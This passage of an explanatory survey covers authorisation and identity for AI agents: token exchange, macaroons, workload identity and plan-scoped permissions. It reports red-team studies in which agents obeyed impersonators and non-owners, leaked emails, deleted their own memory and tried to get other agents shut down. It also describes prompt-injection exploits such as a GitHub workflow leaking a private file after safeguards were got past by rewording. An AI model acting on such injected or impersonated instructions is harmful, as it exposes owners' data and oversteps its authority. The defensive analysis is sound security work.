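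Both sets of rules assume that the software labels each message correctly. The OpenClaw flaw stored other agents' messages as the user's, so a model that followed either document perfectly would still have obeyed the wrong party. The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and whether the models do so has to be tested by experiment.

### Do agents obey people who are not their owners?

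Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and unrestricted shell access. Four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and two, called Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Owners, researchers and agents shared chat servers, so non-owners could talk to the agents, and the outcome depended mostly on the models.

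The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless it looked openly harmful. Doug and Mira listed directories, created and transferred files and ran other commands for a researcher who was not their owner. Another non-owner claimed to be in a hurry and asked Ash, one of the Kimi agents, for a list of emails in a precise format. Ash gave him a list of 124, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

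The wording of a request mattered more than its effect. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a non-owner a social security number that appeared in an email. When asked for the whole email, it gave out the number along with bank and medical details.

The owner's identity was also easy to fake in a new channel. A researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this method.

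Ash had relied on a display name, which anyone can choose. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's standing instructions. That would help, but the model could still fail to compare it with the sender's, whereas the gateway can do so every time, in every channel.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and to save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added new ones. Ash followed these, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. The owner had never approved the rules, and Ash did not check who could change them.

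The agents also refused many requests. One decoded a disguised message that asked it to spread malicious instructions to other agents, and declined to do so. Another declined repeated requests to forge the sender of an email. Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, although it shared storage with the mail server and the researcher pointed out that it could.

One of the refusals was correct but poorly reasoned. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm that nothing was wrong. This check was unreliable because anyone who had stolen the account would have given the same confirmation.

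Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable picture of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. They write that in practice agents satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. That may be a little too strong, because one message from Chris, the owner, was enough to make the agent Ash stay on a server after it had spent more than an hour promising an angry researcher that it would leave. The owner seemed to count for more once he spoke, but he was absent from most of these conversations.

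The study was meant to find failures, and nobody systematically counted the attempts, so it doesn't show how often failures happen. The owners had also given the agents far more access than OpenClaw's guidance recommends for a group of people who might be hostile. By OpenClaw's own standard, much of what happened was the expected result of letting those people talk to the agents. The result is still useful because it shows how much protection the agents' own judgement about whom to obey provided once those people could talk to them.

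### Do agents obey each other more readily?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would run a malicious program on a test machine when the request came from different sources. In the first test, the user asked for it directly. In the second, the instruction was in a document that the agent looked up while answering an innocent question. In the third, an agent without shell access read such a document and asked a second agent, which had shell access, to run the program.

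The researchers tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used six versions of the malicious prompt and ran each up to three times. Seventeen models ran the program at least once when the instruction came from the user, 15 when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. The researchers conclude from this that models apply weaker safeguards to requests from other AI systems.

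Those totals make the models look more alike than they were, because a single success was enough to count a model as vulnerable. Lupinacci and colleagues also report which of the six prompts worked on each model. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | From the user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
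| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Across all 18 models, roughly three-quarters of the prompts worked when they came from the user, just under three-fifths from a document and about four-fifths from another agent. The gap between users and agents is small on average but large for the models that were best at refusing users, such as Llama 4 and the two Claude models. The weakest models refused few prompts even from users, so their gap could not be large.

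The experiment doesn't show that trust in other AI systems caused the gap. The prompts from users and documents included pushy wording, which may have made them look suspicious, while the second agent received only the bare command. Its standing instructions also said that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, so it was set up to follow the first agent's commands. A fairer comparison would give the same agent the same bare command, but with standing instructions saying that users, rather than other agents, would invoke it.

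Even so, the arrangement is realistic, because developers often build systems in which one agent reads outside material and another carries out the work. The second agent then receives a request without the clues that might have made it refuse. Under Anthropic's later rules, the first agent would be the second's legitimate user. The second agent would have no reason to doubt the sender's role, so it would have to refuse on the grounds that the command was harmful.

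The result changed when the researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a narrower tool, meant only for testing a network connection. The tool did not properly check its input, so harmful commands from a user or a document still got through. When another agent made the request, all three models passed only the network address to the tool, and the attack failed. With a file-search tool that could run other programs, the attack succeeded again on all three. A network-testing tool that accepted only a valid address would have protected every model on every route.

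All of these models are now at least a year old, and their exact scores probably don't apply to current ones. Shapira and colleagues used newer models but did not repeat this comparison, and their findings were mixed. When the same non-owner asked two agents to move a file, Mira complied and Doug refused. The agents later discussed the request, and Doug's warning that it resembled an attempt to probe their systems made Mira more careful: Mira agreed to stop complying with requests of that kind.

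### Judgement or code?

One argument for relying on the model is that no list can sort every request. An agent that answers an owner's email has to deal with strangers, and a permitted colleague can ask for something harmful. Doug recognised a pattern across several harmless-looking requests, which a check of the sender's account would have missed. An owner may also want a colleague to arrange meetings but not read mail, and most people won't make the effort to write a rule for every such case.

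However, Doug and Mira ran on the same model but gave different answers to the same request, so an owner cannot rely on getting a consistent decision. The impersonation of Chris also shows that tests can mislead, because several attempts failed and the agent looked safe until somebody tried a new channel. A model's decision can change with the speaker's tone, the apparent urgency of the request or the other content of the conversation, and an attacker controls much of this.

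Code can have serious flaws too, as OpenClaw's record shows. But those flaws have definite causes, so developers can correct them more precisely than anyone can correct a model's judgement. Once OpenClaw's developers stopped identifying owners from the list of people allowed to talk to the agent, no wording of a message could bring that flaw back, and they can write a test to catch it if a later code change does.

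Code should establish who sent a message and limit what that sender can obtain. The model should be able to refuse requests within that limit but not grant anything beyond it. If the model misjudges a sender, that sender still cannot obtain more than the code allows. The model may also refuse legitimate requests, but the owner can overrule it.

This would have changed the worst cases in *Agents of Chaos*. If the file deletion tool had accepted requests only from the owner's account number, using the owner's name in a new channel would not have worked. If the mail tool had returned only messages that the requester had sent or received, Ash could not have given away 124 emails, however urgent the request sounded.

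This approach is somewhat less convenient. A colleague who asks when the owner is free could no longer get an answer from the owner's mail, so the owner would need to provide a calendar tool that shows only free and busy times. The mail tool also has to identify the requester. When another agent passes the request on, the tool may be able to identify only that agent's account, and the agent's statement about who asked is not proof.

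## How can a credential show who authorised an agent, and for what?

When one agent passes a request to another, the receiving system needs better evidence of who originally made it than the agent's own statement. A token can provide that evidence if it identifies both the person who granted the authority and the program using it, and if the system trusts whoever signed the token. Many agents use credentials that identify only one of the two.

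Suppose the maintainer of the example repository asks the AI agent to label issue 40. What the repository's log shows depends on the credential the agent uses:

| Agent's credential | Name in the log | What an investigator cannot tell from the log |
|---|---|---|
| A service-account key that several agents share | The service account | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| A copy of the maintainer's token | The maintainer | Whether the maintainer or an agent acted |
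| A token that names both | The maintainer, with the agent as actor | Whether the maintainer wanted this particular label |

An agent that uses a copy of a user's token is impersonating that user, and this is common. South (2025) reports in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the online login standards body OpenID Foundation, that services often log an agent's requests as if the user had made them. If each agent had its own service account, the log would identify the agent but not the person it was working for. A token that names both solves this if the service logs both names.

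### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who lets an online calendar read their itinerary from an airline. An *authorisation server* issues the calendar a token, which the airline accepts. The token's *scope* lists what its holder may do.

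*Token exchange* lets a program trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as RFC 8693, described by Jones (2020) in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. For issue 40, it could work like this:

1. The maintainer logs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies the maintainer.
2. The agent sends the server this token as the *subject token* and its own token as the *actor token*. It also states which service it wants to use and what scope it needs.
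3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this maintainer. The maintainer's token can name a permitted agent in a field called "may_act".
4. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the repository.

The new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://repository.example.com",
  "exp": 1796466600,
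  "scope": "issues:label",
  "sub": "maintainer",
  "act": { "sub": "sorting-agent" }
}
```

The "iss" field names the server that issued the token, "aud" names the service that should accept it, and "exp" gives the time it expires (here 10:30 UTC on 5 December 2026). The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. If the server signs the token, the repository can detect any change to these fields.

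When the agent asks to label issue 40 at 10:00, the repository checks the token's signature, intended service and expiry time. It then checks that the token's scope covers labels, that the maintainer may add them, and that this agent may do so for the maintainer. The agent could not use the same token to merge pull request 12 because, although the maintainer may merge, the token's scope does not include merging.

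This token closely resembles the principal "B for A" in the logic of Lampson and colleagues. In their system the maintainer signs the delegation, whereas here the repository relies on the authorisation server to report it accurately. Anyone who controlled that server could issue a token in any maintainer's name.

Token exchange does not guarantee delegation. If the agent sends only the subject token, the new token has a subject but no actor, so the agent impersonates the maintainer. Even when the agent also sends an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both the maintainer and the agent. The server should make the agent prove its identity before an exchange, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

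A single request can also cover more access than the agent needs. If it names two permissions and two services, it covers both permissions at both services. An agent that needs to read the repository and write to a separate report store should therefore make two requests, or it may also get permission to write to the repository.

### Adding a second agent

Now suppose the sorting agent asks the merge bot to merge pull request 12. The merge bot exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the authorisation server mistakenly grants it permission to merge. The main fields are now:

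```
{
  "aud": "https://repository.example.com",
  "scope": "pulls:merge",
  "sub": "maintainer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "merge-bot",
    "act": { "sub": "sorting-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and the one inside it identifies the previous actor. According to the IETF standard, the receiving service must decide on the basis of the main fields and the current actor alone. Earlier actors "are informational only". The repository's decision therefore looks like this:

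| Question | Answer | May it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority is this? | The maintainer's, and the maintainer may merge | Yes |
| Which program is asking? | The merge bot, which may merge | Yes |
| What does the scope allow? | Merging | Yes |
| Which program asked the merge bot? | The sorting agent, which may not merge | No |

The repository carries out the merge. It would have refused under the overlap rule, which allows only actions that everyone in the chain has permission to perform, because the sorting agent has no permission to merge. The repository can log the sorting agent's part in the request but cannot use it to decide whether to allow the merge.

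The authorisation server has to catch the problem during the exchange. At that point the incoming token still lists the sorting agent as the current actor and its scope covers only labels, so the server can refuse to issue a token for merging. The standard leaves that choice to the server's policy. If no exchange widens the scope, the final token is safe even though the repository ignores the earlier actors.

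### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Token exchange needs a call to the authorisation server at each step. A *macaroon*, introduced in *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014), is a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

The construction relies on a function called an HMAC, which combines a secret key and a text to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The service that issues the macaroon chooses a secret root key K and an identifier for it. It then computes

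s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

and hands out a macaroon containing the identifier and s₀. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, restriction 2)

Each new code replaces the previous one. The final macaroon contains the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a storage service divides its data into numbered chunks, and somebody narrows full access in two steps (the codes are shortened):

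| Macaroon allows | Text added | How to compute the code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | A random identifier | HMAC(K, identifier) | 90..fc |
| Any operation on chunks 100 to 500 | chunk ∈ {100..500} | HMAC(90..fc, "chunk ∈ {100..500}") | f5..30 |
| Only reading chunks 100 to 500 | operation == read | HMAC(f5..30, "operation == read") | 0a..9f |

Suppose an agent with the read-only macaroon tries to gain write access. It can delete the text "operation == read", but the remaining text requires the code f5..30, and the agent has only 0a..9f. The service uses K to recompute the whole chain from the remaining text, and the result does not match the agent's code. Adding a looser restriction would not help either, because a request has to satisfy every restriction in the macaroon.

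If the example repository accepted macaroons, the workflow could take one that covers the whole repository, add the restrictions "issue == 40" and "operation == add label", and give the AI agent only the restricted macaroon. The workflow would not need a new token from the server, and the agent could restrict the macaroon further before passing it to another program.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, the owner of a private image can email a link that works only for people who prove they belong to a group on an unrelated site. Similarly, a macaroon that permits merging could require fresh proof from an approval service.

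Only the service that holds the root key can check an ordinary macaroon, although Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version without this limit. In a set of slides, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons. OAuth's fields for scope and expiry can serve as restrictions, so a project could add macaroons to an existing OAuth system.

A macaroon's restrictions show what its holder may do, but not necessarily who added them or which agents passed the macaroon along. A token issued through token exchange can show both the agents and the scope, if the server records them correctly. South suggests token exchange where a central server can manage policy, and macaroons or similar tokens where agents need to delegate without waiting for a central server.

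### Proving which program is running

In both designs, the receiving system still has to verify that the right program is presenting the token. Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. The token exchange also relies on the agent having its own token. If the agent gets that token with a stored password, anyone who copies the password can pose as the agent.

*Workload identity* removes the need for a stored secret. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard format for such identities. The SPIRE software checks properties of a running process before giving it a short-lived, signed identity document, which SPIRE renews automatically. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE, related IETF work, as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but note that neither covers authorisation.

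A SPIFFE document could prove that a merge command came from the merge bot's process on the project's own server, but not that the maintainer had delegated anything to the bot. A delegation token could prove the delegation, but if it is a bearer token, a thief could present it. The authorisation server can combine the two proofs by tying the delegation token to a cryptographic key that only the right process holds. The process must then prove it has the key whenever it uses the token.

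Workload identity also doesn't show what the process has read. If the sorting agent's prompt contains an outsider's instruction, its process still gets the same identity document.

### Delegation designed for agents

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed combining these kinds of evidence in three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** comes from the login provider and identifies the person.
- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
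- **The delegation token** refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each. It states when the authority expires and can also list limits and an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

The user signs the delegation token, so the service does not have to rely on an authorisation server's record of what the user agreed to. This is an advantage over ordinary token exchange if users control their own signing keys. But few people manage such keys today, so a provider's software might sign for them.

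The user could describe the agent's limits in plain language. South and colleagues propose that a model translate this description into exact rules, which the user would review and ordinary software would enforce. They don't trust a model to enforce the description by itself, because a phrase like "private emails" is ambiguous and an attacker can manipulate the model.

All of these tokens record the delegation as it stood when somebody issued them. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose keeping delegations in a central record, which the system consults at every request. An agent may view a resource if it meets two conditions:

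- It has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to.
- A chain of delegations leads to it from a person who may view the resource.

In one example, Bob has permission to view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in the engineering department, so it can open the folder. Once the hour ends or someone removes the session, the next access check fails, so nobody has to track down a token.

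However, the basic rules seem to leave a gap, because both conditions concern the agent and neither depends on whom it is currently working for. Suppose a colleague who may not view the folder delegates to the same agent. The agent still meets both conditions because of Bob, so it could open the folder while working for the colleague, which would make it a confused deputy. Giving the agent a separate identity for each person would close the gap.

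### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need an identity system designed from first principles. An agent's instructions, tools and credentials can all change, many copies of a model can run at once, and the same input can lead to different actions. Aegis Labs (2026) took a similar position in a submission to NIST, calling agents a third class of actor alongside people and service accounts. Aegis Labs also used the submission to promote its own specifications for governing agents.

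Others see a mostly familiar problem. In *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST, Fisher (2026) urges organisations to build on existing identity standards and describes many of the challenges NIST discusses as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Spruce Systems (2026), another company that responded to NIST, would attach an agent's identity and permissions to the environment it runs in, as operators already do for packaged programs called containers.

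According to South's paper, traditional service accounts are insufficient for agents, but most companies will probably start with an enhanced form whose token also lists the agent's model, provider and version. A service could use those details to refuse a model with a known weakness, for instance.

The argument for an entirely new system is weaker than it first appears. Otsuka and colleagues mainly compare agents with people, and they show that systems built for human logins fit agents badly. But service accounts are already used by programs that run as many copies and change with each update. Agents are less predictable than most programs, but a new kind of identity would not change that.

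A delegation token can link each request to the person behind it, which a service account alone does not do. Within a single company, giving each agent its own account and using delegation tokens is probably enough. This would be a clear improvement on shared keys and copied logins, and it mostly uses existing standards.

South reports that no popular protocol supports agents that serve several people at once. Each token described above has one subject, so an agent in a group chat would need a separate token for each person and have to use the right one for each request. If the model chooses the token, a persuasive message could lead it to use the owner's token for a stranger's request, so the software that delivers the messages should choose instead.

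NIST is still working out its approach. Its February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session. Galluzzo also refers to a planned project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control their access, although NIST's project page still lists a demonstration as one of several possible results. In October, NIST added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) to its series of posts on the subject.

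PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official, Doug Cossa, said US federal agencies have no unified system for establishing agents' identities.

### When a request crosses organisations

Inside one company, every service can trust the same authorisation server. Another company may not trust that server, and that company can't inspect the infrastructure behind a SPIFFE document. South therefore considers existing methods adequate for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation, but not for chains that cross organisations.

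McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format for such chains. McGuinness illustrates it with a travel booking:

1. A user logs in and receives an ID token.
2. The user's company exchanges the ID token for a signed assertion that the travel provider can accept.
3. The agent takes the assertion to the travel provider's authorisation server and receives an access token.
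4. The agent uses the access token to call a booking tool.
5. The booking tool exchanges the access token for a transaction token and uses it to call an inventory service.

By the last step, the request has involved four tokens or assertions. If each server describes the agent in its own way, the inventory service may not be able to tell who authorised the booking or which program is making it. Under McGuinness's proposal, one field identifies the application registered with the server, another identifies the person or other principal who gave the authority, and a third identifies the actor using it.

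A common format would make the chain readable, but the inventory service would still have to trust the last server's record of it. If that server left out an agent, the service might be unable to detect the omission. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Receipts* proposes adding separately signed evidence of the earlier steps.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) sets out six ways to preserve and check an actor chain. Some disclose the whole chain, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. Full disclosure helps an investigator, but it can show an outside company which agents and suppliers were involved.

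None of these proposals is a standard yet. IETF drafts expire after about six months unless their authors renew them. McGuinness's April draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June draft by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed AIMS, a broader IETF draft on agent identity, and found in April that its security sections were unfinished.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect agents to outside tools, has a related gap. It began without authentication and later adopted OAuth 2.1. According to South, its authorisation rules as of October 2025 covered the connection between the agent's software and an MCP server, but not the server's own connection to a service such as GitHub. If an MCP server uses one GitHub account for everyone, GitHub's log will show only that account, even if the server identified each agent and user.

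MCP also let any client register itself with a server automatically. This made it easy to connect new software, but a server could have many registered clients whose developers were unknown. One proposed remedy is for developers to publish a description of each client at a web address, where the server can check it.

### Taking authority back

If the merge bot exchanges the sorting agent's token at 10:00 for one that lasts an hour, and the maintainer revokes the original at 10:05, the new token may keep working until 11:00. Jones's standard does not link the two tokens, and each implementation can decide whether to pass on a revocation.

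Short lifetimes reduce the problem, and one example token in the standard lasts only 60 seconds. But an agent making ten requests a second could make 3,000 with a token that lasts five minutes. South therefore suggests limiting the number of uses as well. A token good for 20 requests would cap the damage however fast the agent worked, though services that accept the same token would have to share a count of its uses.

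Organisations can also use the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework to send security events, including revocations, between their services in nearly real time. This helps only if the receiving service supports the framework and acts on the message. Ibrahim and Li propose checking a central record at every request, which avoids the delay of waiting for a message but makes every service depend on being able to reach the record.

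Revocation is harder with macaroons because holders can create new ones without telling the issuer. South sees no clear way to pass a revocation down a chain of derived macaroons immediately. All macaroons derived from the same original depend on the same root key, so the service can disable them all by deleting that key. Cancelling only one branch takes advance planning, such as adding a restriction that requires fresh proof from a revocation service.

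Revoking an agent's tokens is also not enough if its account remains active, because whoever controls the account may be able to get new ones. When an organisation retires an agent or suspects an attack, South recommends deleting the agent's identity and removing it from every access list. This requires an accurate record of the agent's credentials, which Cline lacked when it deleted the wrong npm token.

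### A valid token for an unwanted action

A valid token, like a capability, does not stop an outsider's text from influencing how the agent uses the token. If the contributor's text leads the sorting agent to label issue 40 "urgent", the request passes every check. The log attributes the request to the sorting agent acting for the maintainer, and the token does not include the contributor's name.

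The maintainer could issue a token that allows only the label "bug" on issue 40. But the maintainer would first have to read the issue and choose the label, which was the agent's job.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to record what the user wanted. As South describes it, the user first signs an *intent mandate*, which records a general instruction, and later a *cart mandate*, which approves a particular purchase. If the user reads the cart before signing, the signature is good evidence that they agreed to that purchase.

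For tasks the user has authorised in advance, however, the agent can create the cart mandate itself when a purchase meets the intent mandate's conditions. Suppose the user asks for headphones under $100, and text on a seller's page steers the agent to a bad pair for $99. Both mandates would be valid, but they would show only that the purchase met the user's conditions.

An agent can also ask for approval while it works. With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the authorisation server contacts the user on a separate device, and the request can include a message describing the action. If the agent writes that message, anyone who has influenced the agent may also influence the message. Ordinary code should therefore generate it from the exact command that will run.

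## How narrow can an agent's permissions be when its steps are not known in advance?

A token can grant permissions as narrow as one label on one issue, but somebody has to decide which permissions to include. For a fixed program, that means reading the code and listing what it accesses. An agent works out its steps as it goes, and different ways of doing the same job need different permissions.

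Suppose the maintainer asks the AI agent to summarise the month's crash reports in a comment on issue 50. The project has a private store of crash logs and an account with an outside analysis service. The agent could work from the issues alone (plan A), compare them with the private logs (plan B), or have the outside service group the issues (plan C).

| Permission | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Standing grant |
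|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read private crash logs | no | yes | no | yes |
| Send data to the analysis service | no | no | yes | yes |
| Comment on issue 50 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A standing grant that covers all three plans contains four permissions. Plan A uses only two of them, but anyone whose text can steer the agent may be able to use the other two. The standing grant also lets the agent send the private logs to the outside service, which none of the plans involves. With a grant for plan A alone, the worst an attacker could cause is a bad comment. A grant limited to exactly what plan B needs is riskier, because the agent could paste the logs into issue 50, which is public.

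The choice of plan therefore matters as much as trimming the permissions to fit it. Zhou and Zhang write A(π) for the permissions that plan π needs and G for those the agent already holds. They recommend looking first for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G

If the maintainer has allowed the agent only to read issues and comment, plan A stays within those permissions, and the agent should ask for more only if plan A would produce too poor a summary. The agent may not know that until it has read the issues, so Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages, starting with enough to explore and adding what the chosen plan needs.

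An agent can also keep permissions after it stops needing them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action from keeping privileges minimal throughout a task. Under plan B, the agent needs the logs while it compares them with the issues, but not while it writes the comment. Withdrawing access after the comparison would stop it from fetching more logs, though it could still include what it has already read in the comment.

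### Two agents with more access than they needed

GitHub's Agentic Workflows let a team describe a workflow in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. For most issues, it needed only to read that issue and write one comment, but it could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

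Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, but Levi got past them by rewording the request. The demonstration used repositories under a Noma account.

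Some organisations might have a good reason for such wide access, since answering a question about one project can require looking at another. But this agent had both private read access and public write access, like plan B above. It would be safer to let the public-facing agent read only public repositories and send any question that needs private ones to a separate run. A person would then check that run's answer before posting it.

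In the second case, an agent sorted public issues in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its open-source coding agent. Sorting requires reading and labelling issues, and the workflow probably needed a Google Cloud login only to reach the model. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (2026) reports that text in an issue could lead to commands running on the workflow's machine, where a readable file contained a cloud credential. The credential belonged to a service account that could impersonate other service accounts. By impersonating them, an attacker could gain Editor-level access to the cloud project, which allows changes to most of the project's resources.

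The sorting account did not have Editor access itself, so a quick look at its permissions might have missed the problem. Permission to impersonate an account gives the holder all of that account's access, just as the right to edit Lampson's access matrix gives the holder any access it can add there.

Google replied that the project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI issues, which limited what an attacker could have reached there. However, Pillar Security traced the excessive permission to a setup script that Google supplied with its official GitHub Action for running Gemini CLI, and Google's documentation directed users to that script. A company that ran it in a project with other contents could have exposed those contents to the same attack.

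### Fitting permissions to a plan

One way to avoid a standing grant is to wait until the agent has a plan. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that stands between an agent and a user's accounts. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan, which lists the calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers those calls.
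3. If the agent lacks any of them, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted permissions and forwards permitted calls with the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

The permissions are the scopes that each service already offers through OAuth, and each scope permits a group of calls. Taking the narrowest scope for each call can give a poor result, as in this invented example of a plan that reads an issue and adds a label:

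| Scope | Number of calls it permits | Permits reading the issue | Permits adding the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3 | yes | no |
| Editing | 4 | no | yes |
| Sorting | 5 | yes | yes |

The narrowest scope for each call would be "reading" for the first and "editing" for the second. If the two do not overlap, the agent can then make seven different calls. "Sorting" covers both needs and permits only five. MiniScope finds such answers by setting xₛ to 1 for each scope s that it selects and to 0 for the others, then minimising

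Σ cost(s) · xₛ

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of calls it permits. Real services often require this sort of calculation: in Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls have more than one route to authorisation.

Counting calls is a crude measure of danger, because a call that deletes a mailbox counts the same as one that reads a date. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure, but somebody still has to choose it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the lowest-scoring answer is unique. Plans B and C show why a single ranking may be artificial, since neither plan's permissions include the other's. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such alternatives with their tradeoffs.

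MiniScope's calculation can also check a fixed set of tools before anyone uses them. Zhu and colleagues applied it to connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. For each connector, they compared the number of calls that its requested permissions allowed with the number allowed by the smallest sufficient permissions:

| Service | ChatGPT requested | ChatGPT needed | Claude requested | Claude needed |
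|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | not tested | not tested |

Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading email, but its permissions also let it change and delete email. These figures date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

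When the agent revises its plan, MiniScope depends on the user to notice anything odd. In one example from the paper, the user asks the agent to reply to an email, which contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to the mailbox. A careful user would refuse, but someone in a hurry might grant access on the assumption that replying requires it. MiniScope would not prompt the user at all if they had already granted full access permanently.

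### Writing the rules before the agent reads anything

OAuth scopes are often too broad even when MiniScope picks the best ones. A scope for sending mail usually lets the agent write to anyone, whatever the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should also apply to the details of each call, such as its recipient or amount, and to how much data a tool returns. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited limited which tools an agent could use but did not authorise each call by default.

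Conseca, a Google system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), uses a language model to write detailed rules for each task. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and background information the developer trusts. It gives a reason for each rule, and ordinary code then checks every action against the rules.

For a request to answer urgent work emails, the rule-writing model let the agent send mail only from the user's account, only to addresses at the user's company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It also prohibited the agent from deleting email. The rule-writing model never received the contents of the emails, so an instruction hidden in one could not change the rules.

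But the agent's first actions often determine which later actions make sense. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, nobody can name the recipient in advance. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Conseca by a Google team that includes both Conseca authors, adds rules that depend on earlier steps. The agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to someone who appears in last week's list, and only in the amount shown there. The rules are fixed before the agent starts, but code fills in the name and amount from what the bank returns.

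### Changing the rules during the task

In other tasks, the agent finds out during the run that it needs more tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write the initial rules, but lets it propose changes after each tool returns a result. It treats changes that remove permissions differently from those that add them.

In their main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice:

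1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect immediately.
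4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

An attacker might also trick the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent does not rely on the model to label its own proposals correctly. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules P allow and A(P′) the set that the new rules P′ allow, a change takes effect automatically only if

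A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

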